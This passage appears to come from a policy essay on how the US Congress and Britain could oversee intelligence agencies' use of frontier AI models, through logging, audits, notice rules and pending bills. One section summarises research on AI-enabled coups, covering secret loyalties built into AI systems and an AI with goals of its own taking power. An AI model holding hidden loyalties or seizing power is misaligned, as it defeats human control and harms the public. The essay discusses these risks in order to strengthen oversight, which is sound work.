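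Speed is harder to deal with. Deeks said in her lecture that the United States and its allies will need to respond to some cyberattacks faster than people can react, but that two automated systems could then escalate a clash into a real conflict almost by accident. The Pentagon has 48 hours to notify Congress of a sensitive cyber operation, and in that time an AI agent that acted once every ten seconds could take 17,280 actions.

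But approval procedures have never covered every action. The president approves a campaign in a finding, and the surveillance court approves Section 702 collection a year at a time. Officials could approve an agent's targets and permitted methods in advance, on condition that it stop if anything unexpected happens. But they would have to foresee what the agent might do, and if the approval is broad enough, they will have agreed to things they never considered. Having a person check each decision may not help much either. The Brennan Center has described analysts under "immense pressure" to approve AI outputs quickly.

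### Fewer people who know

During the Vietnam War, the US Army watched and infiltrated civil rights and anti-war groups at home. According to Just Security, it used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The public found out in January 1970, when Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, described the programme in a magazine. A few dozen people with a language model and purchased data might now be able to compile as many files, which would leave far fewer people who could tell a reporter about the work.

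Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how much the size of a group matters. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would not stay secret for long. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, the chance that it has come out after t years is

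L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one person talks. Grimes treated this second chance as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential turns the rate into a probability for the whole period.

He estimated p from three secrets that had come out. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, came from PRISM, an NSA programme that Snowden exposed. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it and that there was a 50% chance of exposure within six years. The highest was 60 times greater. It came from a scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI, with 500 people over six years. Applying both rates to a programme known to 30,000 people and one known to 300 gives these chances of exposure:

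| People who know | Leak rate | Within 6 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Low (PRISM) | 50% | 90% |
| 300 | Low (PRISM) | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | High (FBI) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 300 | High (FBI) | 35% | 76% |

At the low leak rate, reducing the group from 30,000 people to 300 makes a leak within six years about 70 times less likely. But the table also shows that, depending on the leak rate, a secret known to 300 people is either almost safe or will probably come out within 20 years.

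Critics attacked the paper's mathematics within days. Grimes had assumed a constant risk of exposure but also applied the formula to groups that shrank as members died. For those groups, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the changing risk over time. The formula for a group of constant size didn't change, so the figures in the table still follow from it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected general formula with the same low leak rate.

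The correction did not settle every objection. The formula uses a probability as if it were a rate, so the rate can never exceed one exposure a year. Even if a million people who couldn't keep a secret knew about a programme, the model would give it a 37% chance of staying secret through the first year. This flaw hardly affects small groups. The data are a more serious problem. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable", and they are certainly rough. Grimes acknowledged that far fewer than 30,000 people knew about PRISM. If the real number was 1,000, the same method gives a leak rate 30 times higher, and a group of 300 would have about a 20% chance of exposure within six years.

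All three of his cases were also secrets that somebody exposed. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compared relying on such cases to judging toupees only by the ones people notice. Including secrets that never came out would lower the estimated leak rate, but nobody can count them. Grimes thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to make up for this.

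The formula also assumes that people leak independently and at the same rate, which is doubtful for a small AI programme. An agency could choose 300 especially loyal people. But some of them might be engineers from an AI company, who can easily find another job and may have joined because they worried about misuse. They would also know much more about the whole programme than most of the Army's 1,500 agents knew about theirs. The formula therefore can't predict when a particular AI programme will leak, but it does support the modest conclusion that an agency which can do the same work with far fewer people has removed many of the people who might have exposed it.

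### Fewer people who can refuse

Employees can also refuse to take part. Bush changed his surveillance programme in 2004 because the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI were ready to resign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) applied this idea to the most extreme case, the seizure of a state, in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the summary they posted under the same title, they point out that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle.

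Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to the paper, leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or a few officials could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The paper names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen in an established democracy.

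One objection is that the plotters would depend on machines instead of people. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A system with goals of its own could then take power for itself. That risk is a reason for a sensible plotter to hesitate, but little comfort to everyone else. It is also far from clear that AI could soon replace the soldiers and officials needed to hold a country, even if it became very good at hacking or planning.

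A much weaker version of the argument is enough to matter for the oversight of intelligence agencies. An official who wants a list of the president's critics has traditionally needed analysts to compile it, and some would have refused or complained to an inspector general. With a suitable model, the official might need only one willing analyst. A model trained to refuse such requests would restore some of the protection, but Congress wouldn't learn of a refusal unless someone reported it.

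Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers audit their models for secret loyalties. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company or faction to control all the systems, but an agency could still choose whichever supplier objects least.

### Records, audits and outside witnesses

AI can also leave better evidence than people do, because a computer system can log every question an analyst asks a model, every document the model opens and every answer it gives, while two officials can agree on something in a corridor and leave no record. An investigator could use the log to see how an American's name came up, even if nobody had typed it. If the imaginary agency stored about five kilobytes for each of its 44 million messages, a year's log would be 220 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary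 laptop.

A log helps only if it covers everything and the agency can't secretly alter it. Filtered searches under Section 702 reportedly went unrecorded, which shows that a log can miss the most important activity. Officials may also destroy damaging records, as the CIA did with its interrogation tapes. Logs also make leaks more revealing, because one person with access to a complete log could expose far more than any employee remembers. Grimes counted the people who knew a secret, which doesn't account for this.

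Auditors could find a common problem by reading a random sample of the log. If one answer in a thousand broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor reading 200 answers a day would finish in 15 working days. But a sample would almost certainly miss a single search for a senator. To find that, auditors could have a second model read the whole log and give a short verdict on each entry, which would cost about $320,000 at the prices used earlier.

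The second model would make mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged one entry in a thousand, someone would have to check 44,000 false alarms, a year's work for one analyst. It might also share the first model's blind spots, especially if both came from the same developer. Auditors could test it by planting violations in a copy of the log and counting how many it found. Even with these flaws, using a model to review the log would be far more thorough than any check inspectors could make of human conversations, but only if the agency gave them the log.

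Developers publish other useful evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what it does badly. Just Security notes that OpenAI, in a report on a 2023 model, warned that the model could be "confidently wrong in its predictions". The same article cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. A legislator without a security clearance can use such findings to ask whether an agency relies on a model for something its developer warned against. Nobody publishes a comparable report on the weaknesses of the CIA's analysts. But system cards describe the version sold to the public, and an agency may have a different one.

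A developer can also be a source of information about what an agency wants. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, *The New York Times* reported that the government had wanted to use the company's models on commercial bulk data about Americans, including their locations and web browsing. The agencies had not volunteered this information. EPIC's *Government AI is coming for your data* used the report to argue that Congress should close the gap in the law before renewing Section 702.

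Patel doubts that companies will do this often, because they profit from selling AI to the military and frequently warn against regulation. Even when a company does object, it may be pursuing its own interests or politics. A Lawfare article called siding with Anthropic against the Trump administration the "easy case", and raised the possibility of a future president whose supplier refused to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Most people who liked Anthropic's refusal would probably want that president to be able to switch suppliers. A committee can use a company's account of such a dispute as evidence without letting the company decide the policy. It would have to hear some of that evidence in closed session, because the employees who know most about how an agency uses a model usually hold security clearances.

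## Which reforms would close the gaps?

Most of the main AI bills before Congress would regulate the companies that build frontier models, and few would require the NSA or the Pentagon to disclose how they use these models. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government will then make the timing and scope of any new law uncertain.

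### Putting CAISI into statute

The most advanced proposal to give CAISI a legal basis is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, but it then stalled. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

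The June text of the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up the centre inside NIST and appoint a director. It would authorise $20 million a year and let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. The White House would have to include the director in any process on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. In 2026 CAISI's staff had to get this kind of access informally.

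The bill does much less for disclosure. The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. The secretary would report every year to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees on the centre's budget, its goals and any worrying new AI capabilities, but would not have to list the models tested or disclose whether an official had blocked publication of an evaluation. Anything a developer gave the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent. The law would also expire after five years, which would help an administration that wanted to close the centre.

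Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act is more generous. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported, and have CAISI license the private auditors who check AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) noted that the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, so the extra money would not make the centre more independent. The draft would also override some state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. In late November Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

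CAISI's funding is easier to agree on than its location. The Science Committee's Republican chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI should perhaps get more than his colleagues' amendments proposed, but the committee put off the decision, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that some members had discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A move to the War Department would bring CAISI closer to people with security clearances, but it would probably also lead to more classification, and the Science Committee would lose its best claim to question the centre.

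### What happened to the Pentagon's test office

Transformer argued that putting CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence. One way to check that claim is to look at the Pentagon's operational test office, which has the statutory basis that CAISI lacks. Congress created the office in 1983 to test whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Senate confirms its director. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to its duties, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how well the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, would survive being hit.

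In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office, saying they would save money. Military Times reported that the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. In 2026 it removed all its public reports from the open internet, including some that had been there for years, although the law requires it to post the annual reports it sends to Congress. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them.

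A Pentagon official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American military weaknesses. This is a serious argument, since a model can find patterns across thousands of pages that no single page reveals. It is more convincing for future reports than for old ones, which any competent foreign intelligence service would have saved long ago. It is also not a reason for the office to have fewer testers.

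Congress's response has been slow. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon would field new weapons faster than its shrunken testing office could find their faults. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth asking for an explanation by 26 August, but neither the warning nor the letter led to any staff being restored.

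Because of the statute, the office still exists, and Warren and Norcross could accuse the Pentagon of breaking a specific legal duty, whereas Ted Budd could only ask the White House to let CAISI publish. But the law did not protect the office's ability to do its work, and nobody was penalized for withdrawing the reports. The AI Security and Innovation Act would protect CAISI even less, since its director would not need Senate confirmation and would have no duty to publish evaluations.

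A stronger version would require a public summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, and a written explanation to Congress whenever anyone outside the centre delayed a summary. It would also set a minimum number of staff and withhold part of the commerce secretary's office budget until the summaries were published. The main objection is that some developers might stop lending CAISI their models if they knew a bad result would become public. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the centre wait to publish until the developer had fixed a flaw.

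### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and pay for yearly audits, and the very largest would also need a licensed outside assessor. The bill is mostly about companies, but several clauses would affect what Congress and the public can learn about government agencies.

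The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to assess what might happen if the NSA lawfully used its model to attack a foreign power grid.

Under the bill, developers would normally publish a report on each new model when they release it. If they supplied a model confidentially for national security reasons, they could postpone the public report until a wider release, provided they sent it to a new under secretary of commerce by the time the agency got the model. For a custom model built for an intelligence agency, this would create a record outside that agency, which may be the bill's most useful contribution to overseeing secret use. But nothing would require the under secretary to pass the report to the intelligence committees, and an agency's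 use of an already public model for a new purpose would not trigger a new report.

Another clause in the bill requires developers to tell the Commerce Department about stolen model weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe a theft has happened. If someone stole a copy from a government laboratory, the 72 hours would start only when the developer found out, and the bill does not require the laboratory to tell the developer.

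The bill is stronger on orders that block a model, such as the one that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days initially, then for renewable 90-day periods. Within three days of issuing each order, the secretary would have to send it to Congress with the reasons and any technical assessment. The secretary would also have to publish longer orders and explain any redactions. These requirements would supply the disclosure that senators had to request by letter in August. A company could challenge a longer order in court.

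The secretary would send these notices to the commerce and judiciary committees but not the intelligence committees, even though the evidence might well come from the NSA. Courts generally could not review the first 45 days, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in that time.

The bill would make this procedure the "exclusive means" for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress used the same phrase in the 1978 surveillance act, and the Bush administration got around it with a secret legal opinion. The clause would probably work better here, because a company knows when the government has blocked its model and can sue, while people under surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. Officials could still avoid the procedure by giving another reason for a restriction, such as economic competition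 with China.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was before the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees in September. Its future depends largely on a dispute over whether states could keep stricter laws. The technology industry wants a single national standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one, but she has not published the full text. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

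### Bills that would give agencies more access

Some legislators think voluntary testing is the main weakness. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department and ban the release of any advanced model whose developer did not take part. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI, with options including nationalisation. The bill has not become law.

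A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA a similar role. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give the agency access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The House sent the bill to two committees, including the Intelligence Committee, which would therefore have a claim to supervise the reviews.

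These bills would let the government judge a model even if its developer objected, and attach a consequence to the result. Without such powers, Britain's AISI could not make Anthropic lend it Mythos 5.1. Gottheimer also argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances to replace government reviews. But the bills would increase the number of powerful models inside secret agencies, so Congress would have more to oversee. The NSA has a particular conflict of interest. If its testers found a new way for a model to break into foreign networks, its hackers would want to use the method, while the developer would want to be told so that it could train the model not to use it.

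The Energy Department has less reason to use the models for spying, and its laboratories have the computers and clearances to test them. But a single programme that held the weights of every leading model would still be a major target for thieves. Congress could lower the risk by letting the department test most models on the developers' machines and requiring it to justify in writing any demand for weights.

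Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its AI system. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would not cover a model that an agency had trained for its own use.

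### Notice to the intelligence committees

To ask useful questions, the intelligence committees first need to know which models the agencies have. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 and Ashley Deeks's proposal for presidential approval both rely on someone in the executive branch to decide which uses of AI are novel or risky. The NSA could, for example, call Mythos a better version of software it already used.

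A rule based on facts would be harder to avoid. Congress could require notice within 30 days whenever an agency gained access to a frontier model in a new form, such as by moving from a hosted service to a copy of the weights. It could also require notice when an agency first used a model on Americans' data or in an operation against a foreign network. In each notice, the agency would name the model, the supplier, the legal authority and the cost, and state whether the developer could see how the agency used the model. An adversary would learn little from most of this information even if it leaked.

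The notices that Congress already gets of sensitive cyber operations and controlled access programmes are a good precedent for such a rule. The objection is that developers now release new versions every few weeks, so committees could get more notices than they can review. Requiring notice only when access or purpose changes, and not for routine updates, would help. A more basic limit is that the committees would still be told in secret, as Ron Wyden was about the phone records programme.

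### Technical staff and access to logs

A legislator who is notified that an agency is using a model still does not know whether the model works. Congress once had its own experts for such questions. In 1972 it set up the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers wrote studies for committees of both parties. In 1988 the office examined the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system and warned of a significant probability that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Many of the system's supporters disagreed, but Congress had an assessment that did not come from the Pentagon.

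A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Reviving it with a small group of cleared AI specialists would help Congress judge agencies' tests better than any reporting rule could, because the specialists could read a classified test and notice that it measured the wrong thing. An agency could still refuse to show them the test, however. Committees could also hire a few such people without a new law, which makes this one of the easier reforms under a divided government. Hiring them would be difficult because AI companies pay much more. Some would probably leave for those companies after a few years, so Congress would need rules on conflicts of interest.

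Auditors have a similar problem with logs of how agencies use their models. The logs are of little use to Congress unless someone outside the agency can read them, and none of the bills discussed here would give the Government Accountability Office that right. In 2010 the House voted to let the office audit intelligence agencies, but the Obama administration threatened a veto. Congress settled for letting the director of national intelligence write the rules for such audits, and those rules have kept the office away from most intelligence work.

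Congress could base a stronger rule on the wording of the FRONTIER Act. The act would give a company's outside assessor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, in unredacted form, and the assessor would have to report any limit on that access. Congress could use almost the same wording to give the audit office's cleared staff access to an agency's model logs.

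Reviewers could count the FBI's improper Section 702 searches because the bureau's system had recorded them, which supports keeping similar logs of what agencies ask AI models. The strongest objection is that a foreign spy who obtained a log of everything the NSA asked a model would learn almost exactly what the agency knew and wanted to know. Auditors should therefore read the logs inside the agency, but on machines the agency cannot search, unlike those Senate staff used at the CIA.

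### Protection for people who report problems

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar AI companies from punishing current or former employees and contractors who report certain problems, including security flaws that could let foreigners steal the technology, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the House version has not had a committee vote.

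Companies worry that employees will reveal trade secrets or make reckless accusations, but a law can protect reports to the authorities without protecting leaks to competitors. The bill's limits matter more for secret agencies. It might protect an engineer who reported that an AI company had ignored a danger in a model it supplied to the NSA, but it would not let the engineer give classified details to a reporter. The agency could also withdraw the engineer's security clearance, a decision that courts rarely overturn.

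CAISI's staff already have better protection on paper. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, and since 2012 it has protected some disclosures about the censorship of research. A scientist who told Congress that the White House had suppressed a finding about a serious danger to public safety could rely on it. But the scientist would have to take any retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, an executive-branch agency whose head Trump dismissed in February 2025.

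The 1989 act does not cover intelligence employees, whose own protections are weaker. In 2019 one of them complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the Justice Department advised the acting director of national intelligence to withhold it from the committees, and he did. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed. The House impeached Trump three months later. The Senate acquitted him, and he dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

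The whistleblower procedure worked in that case only because an official was willing to lose his job over it. Congress could reduce that dependence by having inspectors general send urgent complaints directly to the committees, with a copy to the agency's head. The agency would lose its chance to remove sensitive details first, but this is a small drawback if the only readers are legislators and staff already cleared to see them.

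### A wider remit for Britain's intelligence committee

The simplest of these reforms would be to add AISI to the memorandum that sets out the remit of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which would need the prime minister's agreement but no new law. The committee could then examine AISI's classified work and compare what AISI tells the public with what it tells GCHQ.

The government resisted a similar reform in 2021, when the House of Lords voted to make ministers report to the committee on a new unit that screened foreign takeovers for security risks. The government used its Commons majority to reverse the vote, arguing that the business committee could oversee the unit. Two years later ministers moved the unit to the Cabinet Office, much as they moved AISI in 2026.

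The Intelligence and Security Committee works mostly in private, and ministers could use its involvement as an excuse not to answer the Commons committees that now question AISI in public. The memorandum should therefore cover only AISI's classified work and its dealings with the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence and Security Committee would also need more staff.

The main proposals compare as follows:

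| Proposal | Gap addressed | Evidence from past practice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in statute | No fixed duties or legal basis | The Pentagon's test office survived but lost most of its staff | $20 million to $100 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders | Models blocked without published reasons | Officials secretly bypassed a similar "exclusive means" rule after 2001 | Up to 45 days with little court review |
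| Compulsory government testing | Developers can refuse | AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 | More powerful models in secret agencies |
| Notice to intelligence committees | Legislators may not know which models agencies have | Notice of cyber operations works similarly, but members can't speak publicly | Paperwork |
| Cleared technical staff | Committees can't judge secret tests | The Office of Technology Assessment challenged the Pentagon's claims | Salaries and conflicts of interest |
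| Auditors' access to logs | Nobody outside sees how agencies use models | Search records exposed the FBI's misuse | A valuable target for spies |
| Whistleblower protection | Insiders risk their careers | The 2019 complaint reached Congress only after a fight | Some disclosure of company and agency secrets |
| Wider remit for Britain's committee | No cleared committee clearly covers AISI | The government refused a similar change in 2021 | Possibly less public questioning |
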